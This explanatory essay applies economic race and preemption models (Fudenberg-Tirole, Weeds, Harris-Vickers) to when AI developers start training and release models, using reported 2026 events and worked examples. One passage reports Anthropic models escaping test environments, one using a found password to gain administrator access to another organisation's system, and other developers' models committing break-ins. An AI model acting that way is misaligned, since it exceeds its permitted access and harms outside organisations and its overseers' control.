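# When competing AI developers start and release dangerous models: race theory and the evidence

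## What does a developer decide when it sets the date of a risky project?

A race model describes two or more parties who want the same prize and each choose when to act. Economists first built such models for companies competing over patents and new products. Race models also apply to developers of advanced AI, who choose when to begin training a large model and when to release it, knowing that a rival may do so first. These choices can harm outsiders if thieves copy the AI model or it behaves badly while its developer tests it.

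Companies do move these dates. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

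### What each step commits, and where it can go wrong

For each model, a developer decides when to start pretraining, when to start reinforcement learning, when to begin using the model inside the company, and when to release it.

Pretraining is the long computation in which a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text and other data. It uses so many chips that it leaves fewer for other work. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors that do this work) at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, the size suggested by the trend of earlier GPT models, would have occupied about half of them for three months. He thought that "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips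 to serve customers and run experiments. Developers have since bought many more chips, but they still don't have enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and that it runs all its capacity as one pool for training, research and serving.

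Anthropic commits money to computing long before it uses the chips. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which Tom's Hardware calculated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic had bought that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts that Reuters had earlier looked at a confidential version of the prospectus, which put planned spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade. Reuters found that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe it regardless of use.

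So a developer that postpones a run saves very little rent. When it sets the date, it decides how to use the chips until then. If it is turning customers away, it can use the chips to serve them, and the delay probably costs it less than one would expect from the size of the run.

Staff are harder to reassign than chips, and engineers working on a training run are not fixing security holes. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving teams, and began moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

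The danger specific to this early stage is theft. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, and an intruder can copy the file that holds them. Anyone with a copy can remove any safeguard that the developer adds later. A developer therefore has reason to finish its security work before pretraining begins, even if it does not plan to sell the model for another year.

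Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Transformer reported that, for a time, this kind of training on pretrained models gave gains comparable to those from more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost, though the costs were converging by late 2025. A developer can also expand RL gradually, adding tasks and chips month by month, so it is less of an all-or-nothing decision than a pretraining run.

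A model begins to act during RL and testing, when it runs code and uses other software, so it can do damage before it has any customers. Four Anthropic models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the tests connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One of them kept working at an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026, according to the dated list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

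A developer can start using a model internally well before release, and outsiders may not hear of it. Internal use draws on the same pool of chips and speeds up the company's work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the acceleration to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The risk is that a model with an undiscovered flaw helps to build its successor, or abuses the access that employees have given it. Lotz reports that, under an experimental rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier (the most capable that any developer has) before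 using it for research on more capable ones.

Developers earn revenue from a model once they release it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving its paying customers, so each month of delay in releasing a finished model is expensive. Release also lets people misuse the model, for example to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The likelihood of misuse depends on the safeguards and how well the developer has tested them, and building and testing them takes time. A company that trains a model early can still delay its release. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

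### The value of waiting and the cost of being second

A developer with no rivals would still have to pick a date. Waiting costs it revenue, but in the meantime chips get cheaper, its safeguards improve, and its researchers learn things they would otherwise learn halfway through an expensive run. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, gave this learning as the reason to experiment before a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Transformer suggests that xAI may not have waited long enough with Grok 4. The company pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspected that it lacked better methods that other developers had found through experiments. This is only one model, and nobody has tested the suspicion by rerunning Grok 4 with better methods.

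A developer that releases second may find that customers have already signed with a competitor and that the leader is already using its model to build the next one. Transformer attributes the timing of GPT-5 to competition. In its account, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of a much larger model, but intense market pressure led it to release GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, with less pretraining than its predecessor and more work on reasoning. This is a journalist's reconstruction. It is plausible, though the shortage of chips would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction even without a rival.

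In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, NDTV reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads a stronger claim in the document, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. Companies list even unlikely risks in prospectuses, so the warning is better evidence that Anthropic worries about falling behind than of how much falling behind would cost.

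A line of arithmetic puts the two forces side by side. Let V be what the developer gains by waiting three months, after subtracting the revenue that arrives late. Let L be what the first developer to finish earns and F what the second earns, and let p be the extra chance, created by the delay, that the rival finishes first. The developer should wait if

V > p × (L − F).

Suppose that waiting is worth $60 million to a developer, and that finishing first earns $2 billion while finishing second earns $1.5 billion. If the delay adds 10 percentage points to the rival's chance of winning, it costs the developer $50 million on average, so the developer should wait. If it adds 20 points, it costs $100 million, and the developer should go ahead now, even though the project itself is the same.

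### Terms from game theory

The difference L − F is the *first-mover advantage*, $500 million in the example. It can be negative. If the second developer can copy the first one's methods for a tenth of the cost, each may prefer to let the other go first.

The chance p depends on when the rival decides to act, and the rival is making the same calculation. Economists deal with this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two companies can each start in January or in June. If both wait until June, each makes a profit of 10. If both start in January, with worse safeguards, each makes 6. If one starts in January while the other waits, the early one makes 12 and the late one 3. January is more profitable whichever month the other company picks, so the only equilibrium is for both to start then. Both would prefer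 that both wait, but neither can bring that about alone. If the profit from starting alone were 9 instead of 12, waiting together would become a second equilibrium, and which of the two came about would depend on what each company expected the other to do.

A *sunk cost* is money that the developer has already spent or committed and cannot get back. Suppose it has spent $800 million on a run that needs another $200 million, and then a rival's release cuts the value of the finished model to $300 million. The developer should still finish, because the model is worth more than the remaining $200 million, although it would not have started a $1 billion project for a model worth $300 million. Rent under a contract that the developer cannot cancel is sunk even before the run starts.

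A threat is *credible* if whoever made it would be better off carrying it out when the time came. Suppose company A tells company B that if B starts early, A will start the next day. If B starts early anyway, A would make $30 million by rushing and $50 million by continuing its safety work. A would therefore continue, and B can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter B. If A had already finished its safety work and would make $60 million by starting at once, B should believe the threat.

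The *hazard rate* is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At 1% a month, the chance of a disaster within a year is 11.4%, slightly less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if no disaster has happened earlier.

### Whether, how carefully, and when

People who talk about an "AI race" tend to mix three questions together. The first is whether rivals all race or some stay out. The second is how much care they take, meaning how much they spend on security, testing and research into making models behave as intended. The third is what date they set for a risky project.

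Amodei has written about whether to build AI, how carefully to build it, and when. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that people used to ask only whether to build it, as if its dangers were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and he replies that the odds depend on how developers build it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

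A company can change its level of care and its start date separately. It can hire fifty security engineers and still start the run on the planned day, or start three months late and do nothing useful with the extra time. A company with no competitors might be both early and careless. Anthropic's delay changed the date and the care together, since the company meant to spend the extra weeks on security and alignment, so the two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

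Models of timing usually assume that the rivals are in the race and represent care by the start date, with a later start meaning a lower hazard. Whether delay does lower the hazard is an important empirical question. If six months of safety work halves a 1% monthly hazard, the chance of disaster in the first year of operation drops from 11.4% to 5.8%. If the work left the hazard unchanged, the developer would face the same 11.4% half a year later, and the only benefit of delay would be that everybody had six more months before the danger began.

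### Companies and states

Two American companies compete under one government, which can inspect both and order both to wait. No government has that authority over the United States and China, and a state may want to be first for military reasons that have little to do with sales. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but only about an eighth of a 12-month lead over a Chinese one.

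How much slowing is enough depends on which of these rivalries one has in mind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) takes Amodei to imply that a slowdown among American companies could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take, which cannot be determined from a race model.

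Most race models describe players competing for a prize over time, and they treat companies and countries alike as players. This is reasonable as far as the logic goes, since comparing V with p × (L − F) works for either. But the values will differ between a company that fears losing customers by the spring and a government that fears losing a war.

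## Why does fear of a rival bring the date forward?

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two rival companies deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper the longer they wait. They showed that when each company sets its date by guessing the other's, the result can be *preemption*, which means acting earlier than one would alone so as not to be beaten. An AI developer deciding whether to wait for better safeguards faces much the same choice.

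### Leading, following and moving together

The model compares three values at each date t, all in today's money:

- The value of leading, L(t), is what a company gets if it moves at t and its rival then makes its best response.
- The value of following, F(t), is what a company gets if its rival moves at t and it then makes its own best response.
- The value of moving together, M(t), is what each company gets if both move at t.

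Each company wants to be the one that moves at t if L(t) is larger than F(t), and would rather let the other go first if L(t) is smaller.

Suppose two AI developers have equally good models. The first to launch, t years from now, gets 100 − 120e^(−0.5t), in millions of dollars. The subtracted term is the cost of immature safeguards, which is $120 million for a launch today, $73 million in a year and $16 million in four years. The other developer gets $20 million when the first launches. Both discount future money at 10% a year, so a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−0.1t) dollars today.

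A lone developer would choose the launch time t that maximizes e^(−0.1t)(100 − 120e^(−0.5t)). Early on, another month of safety work saves more than the delay costs. The saving and the cost are equal at about 3.95 years, and a launch then is worth about $56 million today.

| Date of the first launch (years) | Value of leading ($ million) | Value of following ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 19 |
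| 0.81 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 25 | 18 |
| 2 | 46 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 15 |
| 3.95 | 56 | 13 |

Suppose developer A plans to launch at 3.95 years. B gets almost $56 million if it launches the day before and $13 million if it doesn't, so it plans to launch the day before. A can work this out, so it plans to launch a day before that. The same argument applies at three, two and one years, because leading is worth more than following at each of those dates.

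The undercutting stops at about 0.81 years, where 100 − 120e^(−0.5t) equals 20. Before then, a developer would do better to let its rival launch first. One developer therefore launches at 0.81 years and the other takes the second prize. Each expects about $18 million, so neither prefers one role to the other.

Fudenberg and Tirole call this *rent equalization*, a rent being the gain that a company makes from the project. If one developer had launched at 3.95 years, its gain would have been $43 million larger than the follower's. Fear of preemption removes this difference, mostly by reducing the developers' combined gain, which falls from about $70 million to $37 million. Both would prefer to toss a coin for the right to launch at 3.95 years, since each would then expect about $35 million. But the loser of the toss could still launch early, and would want to.

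The developer that launches at 0.81 years also accepts a safeguard cost of $80 million, compared with $17 million at the date it would have chosen without a rival. In this example the developer pays that cost itself, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a loss falling equally on both rivals would not affect the comparison.

How far a rival brings the launch forward depends heavily on the second prize. If that prize rises from $20 million to $60 million, the launch moves to about 2.2 years and each developer expects about $48 million, not far below what a lone developer would make. If it falls to zero, the launch comes at about 0.36 years, when the safeguard cost uses up the entire $100 million, so neither developer gains anything from building the model.

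### When both can wait

The undercutting argument holds only if each company can see what the other does and neither can bind itself to a date. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of these models, Hoppe (2002) contrasts this with earlier work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which companies had to fix their dates irrevocably at the start. In Reinganum's model, one company moves first and keeps a larger profit because the other cannot undercut it.

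In the original model, the follower chooses when to catch up. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) describes four levels of profit. A company earns most when it alone has the new technology, less when both have it, less still when neither does, and least when only its rival has it. Each company pays once to adopt, and the price falls over time.

Suppose two companies earn $10 million a year each with the old technology and $12 million each if both adopt the new one. If only one adopts, it earns $16 million a year and the other earns $9 million. Adoption costs $100 million today and $100e^(−0.5t) million after t years. The discount rate is again 10%.

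If the companies could fix their dates in advance, one would adopt the new technology at 4.6 years and the other at 6.0. In today's money, the leader would gain $9.6 million and the follower $7.4 million, compared with both keeping the old technology for good. If they can watch each other and react, the first adoption comes at 3.1 years, the second stays at 6.0, and each company gains $6.4 million. Preemption therefore leaves both worse off, including the company that would have come second anyway.

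Each would make even more, $8.4 million, if both adopted at 6.8 years. With these numbers they can't keep to that date, because either one could make $9.6 million by adopting at 4.6 years instead.

But suppose the laggard earns $7 million a year instead of $9 million. It now loses more by being behind, so it catches up at 5.0 years instead of 6.0. A company that adopts alone at 4.6 years then leads for about four months instead of about 17, and gains $7.2 million, less than the $8.4 million it would get by waiting. Neither company has a reason to adopt early, so adopting together at 6.8 years becomes an equilibrium.

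This is the second equilibrium that Fudenberg and Tirole found. Late joint adoption can hold when the gain from preemption is small enough, which Hendricks notes is likely when the follower would react quickly. But the early equilibrium remains. If each company in the modified example expects the other to preempt it, one of them adopts at 2.9 years and each gains only $2.8 million. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that the late date is the more reasonable prediction because both companies are better off with it. That seems right for two companies that understand each other well, but it is less obviously right otherwise, since the model doesn't cover how they come to expect the same thing.

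The result has two other limits. Rent equalization holds for two companies, but Fudenberg and Tirole show that it does not generally hold for three or more, so some of them may come out ahead. It also assumes that each company is sure the other would be willing to go first, and Hendricks found that even a small doubt about this causes some delay.

### Waiting for news

We have assumed so far that the companies know exactly what they will earn. Real developers don't, which gives them a separate reason to wait. A company that waits can drop the project if the news is bad, before it has spent the money, and go ahead if the news is good. Finance theorists call this freedom a *real option*, by analogy with an option to buy shares, and it can be worth a lot even when starting now would be profitable.

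*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) models two companies competing for the same patent. Each can start research by paying a fixed sum K, which it cannot recover. The value of the patent rises and falls at random. Once a company has started, it has a constant chance h per year of making the discovery, whether or not the other has started. The first to make the discovery gets the patent, and the other gets nothing.

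A lone company in this model starts when the patent's value reaches a trigger. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the trigger is

β/(β − 1) × (r + h)/h × K,

where r is the interest rate. The part (r + h)/h × K is the value at which the research just breaks even, allowing for the wait before a discovery. The factor β/(β − 1) is the extra margin that the company demands because of uncertainty. It depends on the interest rate and on the volatility σ, a measure of how widely the patent's value swings, through β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²).

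Suppose K = $100 million, the interest rate is 4%, volatility is 20% a year and h = 0.2, so that a discovery takes five years on average. The research breaks even when the patent is worth $120 million. These values give β = 2, which makes the trigger twice the break-even value, so a lone company waits until the patent is worth $240 million.

With a rival, the first company starts when the patent is worth only about $126 million, and the second starts at about $293 million. Competition cuts the leader's margin for uncertainty from $120 million to $6 million. If both waited for the best common trigger, they would start at $440 million. They can't sustain that with these numbers, because when the patent is worth $200 million, starting alone is worth about $43 million to a company and continuing to wait with its rival is worth only about $21 million.

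With other numbers, rivalry delays research. A company that starts research gains only a head start, and its rival, which now risks losing the patent while it waits, starts sooner than it otherwise would. If discovery is slow, the head start is worth little and starting mainly sets off a race, so each company may hold back. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race until one tries to break away.

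In her numerical results, joint delay becomes more likely with higher volatility, a higher interest rate, or a lower chance of a quick discovery. Two rivals that wait together wait longer than a lone company would, because each knows that the other will start at the same moment and may well win. When they start, research spending jumps. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the early race remains an equilibrium even where joint delay is possible, and either company may start it only because it fears the other will.

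In the related model of *Networks, options and preemptions*, which adds network effects, more uncertainty can bring the first adoption forward instead of delaying it.

An AI developer unsure how much a larger training run would be worth has a similar reason to wait, but Weeds's model assumes that a company's chance of discovery stays the same however long it has been working. Weeds points out that if companies learned as they went, the leader would have a lasting advantage and more reason to preempt. AI developers learn as they go and also pay for much of their work in steps, so her model probably makes joint delay look easier than it would be for them.

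### When each wants the other to go first

In the launch example, a developer that launches first at 3.95 years receives about $83 million before discounting. If the second prize were $90 million, the first-mover advantage would be negative, so no developer would have a reason to hurry.

The second prize can be that large if the follower learns from the leader's mistakes. In Hoppe's model, a new technology is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and everyone finds out which when the first company adopts it. The follower can avoid a bad technology at no cost. When p is high, there is little to learn and the companies preempt each other as before. When p falls below a threshold, the follower earns more than the leader, so the companies stop preempting each other. A small fall in p across the threshold makes both companies better off, even though the technology is slightly less promising,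 because they no longer waste its value by racing.

So a risky project can lead to less racing than a safe one. This holds only if the follower survives the leader's mistake and sees enough of it to learn from it. A developer whose model fails because of a poor training method may not reveal what went wrong, and a follower may then have to repeat the experiment.

### A model of AI release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies preemption to AI. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete". In the paper's setup, two companies each start developing an AI model on the same day and choose when to release it. A model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first company to release gets a fixed share of the market, more than half, and the second gets the rest. Release also harms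 society, though higher-quality models do less harm, and the companies ignore this harm.

Qi concludes that competing companies release earlier than a lone company would, and that all of them release earlier than would be best for society. In his main example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market. Under competition, the first release comes at 0.38 units of time. A lone company would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. Fear of the rival accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the competitive date and society's best date, and indifference to outsiders accounts for the rest. That split depends on how heavily Qi weights the harm, which he does not estimate from data.

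The assumption that a better model is always safer is more doubtful. It is reasonable if "better" means thoroughly tested and with few bugs. But if "better" means more capable, extra development can make the model more dangerous, and waiting helps only if the developer spends the time on safeguards.

The preprint also has errors that affect its conclusions. Qi states that both companies release at 0.38, but one of them would gain by waiting. If both released then, each would get half the market, worth about 0.15 in the model's units, while a company that waited until 2.40 and took the remaining 30% would get about 0.21. One company should therefore release early and the other much later, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Qi himself proves that the two cannot release together before the lone company's date. He predicts that releases will cluster and takes the release of four leading models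 within a few days of one another in November 2025 as confirmation, but his model does not explain such clustering, even if it is real.

Qi's own algebra does not support the result he calls his most striking, that a mandatory waiting period between announcing a model and releasing it would make models worse. He argues that companies would announce earlier to get ahead and could not improve the model afterwards. But a fixed wait delays the leader's income and the follower's by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. Companies would announce on the date when they would otherwise have released, then release a model of the same quality later. A waiting period might still backfire for some other reason, but Qi has not shown that it would.

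His basic result, that rivals release too early, doesn't depend on these errors, because it follows from the same undercutting as in the launch example. Knowing the actual size of the first company's share would be more informative, because the release date in the model depends strongly on it.

### Predictions to test

The launch example predicts that the first launch will come earlier when the first prize is larger, when the rival is closer, or when being second pays less. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the dates.

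| | Lone developer launches at (years) | First of two rivals launches at (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.95 | 0.81 |
| First prize raised from 100 to 110 | 3.76 | 0.58 |
| Second prize raised from 20 to 60 | 3.95 | 2.20 |
| Rival's safeguards one year behind | 3.95 | 1.81 |

The size of the first prize is the weakest test of whether developers fear a rival. A larger market brings the launch forward by 0.24 years for rivals, but also by 0.19 years for a lone developer, because delay now costs more. Finding that companies move faster in larger markets is therefore weak evidence that they fear each other. The second prize and the distance of the rival are better tests because neither would affect a lone developer's launch date.

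The size of the lead matters because a leader needs to move only just before its rival would be willing to. In Hendricks's summary of several preemption models, one company adopts "as soon as it is profitable for its rival to do so". A rival whose safeguards are a year behind becomes willing to launch a year later, so the leader can wait a year longer. A leader more than about 3.1 years ahead could launch at 3.95 years, the date it would choose if it had no rival.

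Qi contradicts himself on how the gap between developers affects when they launch. In one part of the preprint he says that a developer with a slower rival races harder, but in his list of predictions he says that a developer with a large lead waits longer. The second answer is better, because a developer gains nothing by launching long before its rival would want to.

All three predictions assume that the rivals are in the early equilibrium, which they may not be. In the adoption example, cutting the laggard's profit from $9 million to $7 million moved the early date forward from 3.1 years to 2.9, but it also made it possible for both companies to wait until 6.8. A small gap between rivals can also encourage rushing while reducing its benefit. Amodei sees a gap of a few months between the leading American developers, which suggests a strong threat of preemption, but also that a developer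 that rushed would not stay ahead for long. Predicting which effect is larger would require knowing how quickly each developer could respond to the other's launch, as well as how far apart they are today.

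## How does investing in steps decide who stays in the race?

In the launch example, a developer could pick any day to launch and pay the whole cost that day. In practice, a developer that wants to release a large model has to arrange a data centre, fill it with chips, run experiments, pretrain the model and then train it further with RL. Economists call this *incremental investment*, which means spending on a project in steps, each of which reduces the remaining cost.

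A developer can credibly threaten to race only if it would gain from finishing, so each step it has already paid for makes its threat more credible.

### A race of three steps

Suppose developers A and B take turns, with A going first. Each needs three steps to finish. On its turn, a developer either pays 3 for one step or passes. The first to finish wins a prize of 10, the other wins nothing, and neither can get its money back.

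We can solve this by *backward induction*, which means working out what happens near the end and using that to work out the earlier moves.

| Steps that the developer to move needs | Steps that its rival needs | What the developer to move does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Takes the step and wins |
| 2 | 1 | Passes, since the rival is about to finish |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Takes a step and wins on its next turn |
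| 3 | 1 or 2 | Passes, since the rival would win anyway |
| 3 | 3 | Takes a step, and the rival gives up |

Suppose both developers need two more steps to finish. The developer whose turn it is takes one and will finish on its next turn, before its rival can take two. The rival sees this and stops investing. So a developer that needs three steps while its rival needs two should not take a step, because both would then need two and the rival would move next and win.

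At the start, therefore, A takes a step and B gives up without investing anything. A invests 9 in total to win a prize of 10. B is just as capable as A and would have won if it had moved first. It stays out because, after the first step, A needs to invest only 6 more to win the prize and would finish the race no matter what B did.

If the prize is 8, nobody starts, because three steps cost 9. If A announced that it would race, B would have no reason to believe it. But if A has already completed one step, perhaps because it bought the equipment for another purpose, it has only 6 left to pay for a prize of 8, so B has reason to believe it will finish. If A paid 3 for that first step, it loses 1 by finishing, but would lose 3 by stopping.

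Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found much the same pattern in a more general two-player race. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, the rival affects the winner's pace only in the first stage.

To see why the first stage is special, suppose a developer can also take two steps in one turn for 6.5, slightly more than the cost of two single steps. In a race of four steps for a prize of 14, the first developer to move takes two steps at once, because if it took only one, its rival would take two and get ahead. The rival then gives up, and the leader takes its last two steps one at a time.

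The developer closest to the finish doesn't always win. Harris and Vickers show that the outcome also depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, and how efficiently it makes progress. Suppose each step costs 3. A developer that needs three steps but values the prize at 8 will not start, because finishing would cost 9. A rival that needs four steps and values the prize at 13 will spend the necessary 12 and win.

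A developer may also need money that it never spends. In the earlier race of three steps for a prize of 10, with a double step still costing 6.5, the first to move can win by taking one step at a time, at a cost of 9. But if it can raise only 9, it will lose to a better-funded rival. After its first step it has 6 left, too little for a double step. If the rival then takes a step too, both need two more, and only the rival can afford to take them together. The first developer would therefore do better not to start.

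### When any lead is enough, and when a follower can overtake

In real research, nobody knows in advance how many steps a discovery will take. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines whether a small lead can still be decisive when discovery depends on luck. In its simplest model, a company's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with the time it has spent on research. A company working alone would make a profit, but if two companies both continued until one succeeded, both would expect a loss.

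They proved that the company that starts first stays in and the other drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind. Once a company has enough experience, its chance of discovery is high enough that it would stay in whatever its rival did. The leader reaches that point first, while the follower would still lose money by continuing and so would have to quit. The follower therefore does better to quit at the start than to pay for research in the meantime. Its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good as the leader's, but it has no way of getting ahead.

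The result changes if the follower can overtake, which Fudenberg and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. In their model, research has two stages, and the first ends with a preliminary invention. A company that is behind may get lucky, finish the first stage before the leader, and drive the leader out.

Suppose the patent is worth $100 million and each stage takes a company two years on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. The first stage costs $30 million a year and the second $10 million a year. Without discounting, a company that reaches the second stage alone expects to make $80 million from there, the value of the patent minus two years of costs. A company still in the first stage would expect to lose $10 million by continuing, so it quits. When both are in the first stage, each spends $30 million on average before one of them finishes it, and each has an even chance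 of finishing first and making the expected $80 million. Each therefore expects to make $10 million overall, so both compete. If neither ever quit, each would lose $5 million on average.

In this example, past research doesn't improve a company's chances, so neither company is ahead until one finishes a stage. Fudenberg and colleagues also study a version where experience does improve a company's chances in the first stage. Depending on the numbers, the follower may then drop out at once, keep going until a cut-off date, or keep going unless the leader makes an early breakthrough.

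In the third model, companies choose their pace each period and learn only afterwards what their rival did, so a follower can also catch up in secret. Going twice as fast costs more than twice as much. A company two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If two companies are level and near the finish, both go fast.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, and two steps in the same period cost 4. If one company needs two steps to win and its rival needs four, the rival gives up, and the leader takes one step at a time and spends 2. If both companies need two steps, each takes two at once for an even chance of winning, and together they spend 8. The close race ends one period sooner than the uneven one and costs 6 more in total.

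Suppose instead that the leader needs one step and the follower two. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and then the leader would have no reason to sprint. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random: with these numbers, the leader sprints 60% of the time, and the follower quits 70% of the time and sprints otherwise.

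The faster companies learn about each other's progress, the smaller the gap at which a follower gives up. Learning twice as often halves that gap. With no lag in learning, even the slightest lead makes the follower give up, as in the simplest model. So secrecy can keep a race going that openness would end. Fudenberg and colleagues note that being behind can still be worth something if the lag is long enough and discovery involves enough luck.

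### Effort in a close race

In these models a follower often stops altogether. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied races in which luck affects progress and both players can vary their effort. They found that the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. Only the gap matters in their main model, but under certain conditions they get the same results in a related model where each player's distance from the finish matters.

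To see how large the effect can be, suppose two developers complete steps at random, at a rate that depends on their effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The first to finish takes the whole prize. The table gives each developer's equilibrium effort, scaled so that 100 is the effort each makes when both have one step left.

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
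|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 54 | 54 | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 57 | 38 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 25 | 10 | 94% |

A developer with one step left works four times as hard when its rival is level as when its rival is two steps behind. The leader eases off in the second case because the rival is unlikely to catch up before the leader finishes. The rival eases off even more but doesn't quit, since a lucky run could bring it level.

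A developer one step ahead works slightly harder (57) than it did when both developers had two steps left (54), because it is nearer the prize. Tests of the theory should therefore compare developers at the same distance from finishing. Otherwise, a leader's speeding up near the end of a project, which the model predicts, could be mistaken for evidence against the theory.

### What it costs to make a threat

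In the launch example, the developers undercut each other only because each could threaten, at no cost, to launch a day before the other. In *Preemptive Investment Timing*, Mills (1988) considers two or more companies that could each make a one-time investment. If companies can make credible threats at no cost, preemption brings the investment forward until the investor gains nothing. If credible threats are costly, as they are when companies invest in steps, the investor's timing and profit are nearly the same as if it had no rivals.

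The three-step race suggests why. B would have to pay for a step before anyone would believe its threat. If A already has a step, B would lose that money, so B doesn't make the threat and A has little to fear.

Free threats can waste far more than costly ones. In the launch example with no second prize, free threats wasted the entire gain of about $56 million. If Mills's result held there, costly threats would keep the launch close to the lone developer's date and preserve most of that gain.

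This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to take their time, but the rush may move to an earlier stage. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that finishing the first stage becomes a prize if it secures the rest of the race. In the three-step race, the right to go first is worth 1, and A and B might well compete for it. AI developers might likewise hurry to secure chips and electricity years in advance, then take more time over training. Release dates alone would not show that competition.

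A leader may also have to keep spending to hold off its rival. *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost* (Ruble, 2019) models two companies that want to enter a market while the price of the equipment falls. Company 1 can buy its equipment a little at a time, where its rival can see. Company 2 has to buy everything at once. The more equipment company 1 has, the sooner it would follow if company 2 entered first, and the less company 2 would gain from entering first. Company 1 therefore buys just enough to keep its rival from entering, until it is worth buying the rest at once.

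Suppose the market is worth $100 million to a company that has it alone and $40 million to each of two that share it. The equipment costs 120e^(−0.5t) million dollars after t years, and the discount rate is 10%. If neither company can buy in steps, the first enters after 2.7 years. With visible steps, company 1 starts buying then but doesn't enter until 3.2 years, when it has 31% of the equipment and buys the rest. It would wait until 3.95 years if its rival could not enter first. In this example, steps therefore reverse about two fifths of the 1.25 years by which competition brings entry forward. This is less than Mills's result might suggest, because company 2 can still enter in a single move and needn't spend anything beforehand to make its threat of entry credible.

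### Which AI investments commit a developer?

Ruble writes that spending works in this way only if a company makes it fractional, irreversible and public. One of his examples of fractional spending is Google, which in the late 1990s linked ordinary personal computers instead of buying one expensive system, so that it could add capacity gradually. AI developers can divide their spending too, but it is less clear how much they could recover by stopping, or how much their rivals can see.

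Whether a developer stays in the race depends more on how much it could recover by leaving than on how much it has paid. In the earlier race for a prize of 8, A holds one step and would gain 2 by finishing. It should finish if it can sell that step for 1, but sell and leave if it can get 2.5. So a developer may own a lot of equipment and still not be committed to racing, because it could sell the equipment.

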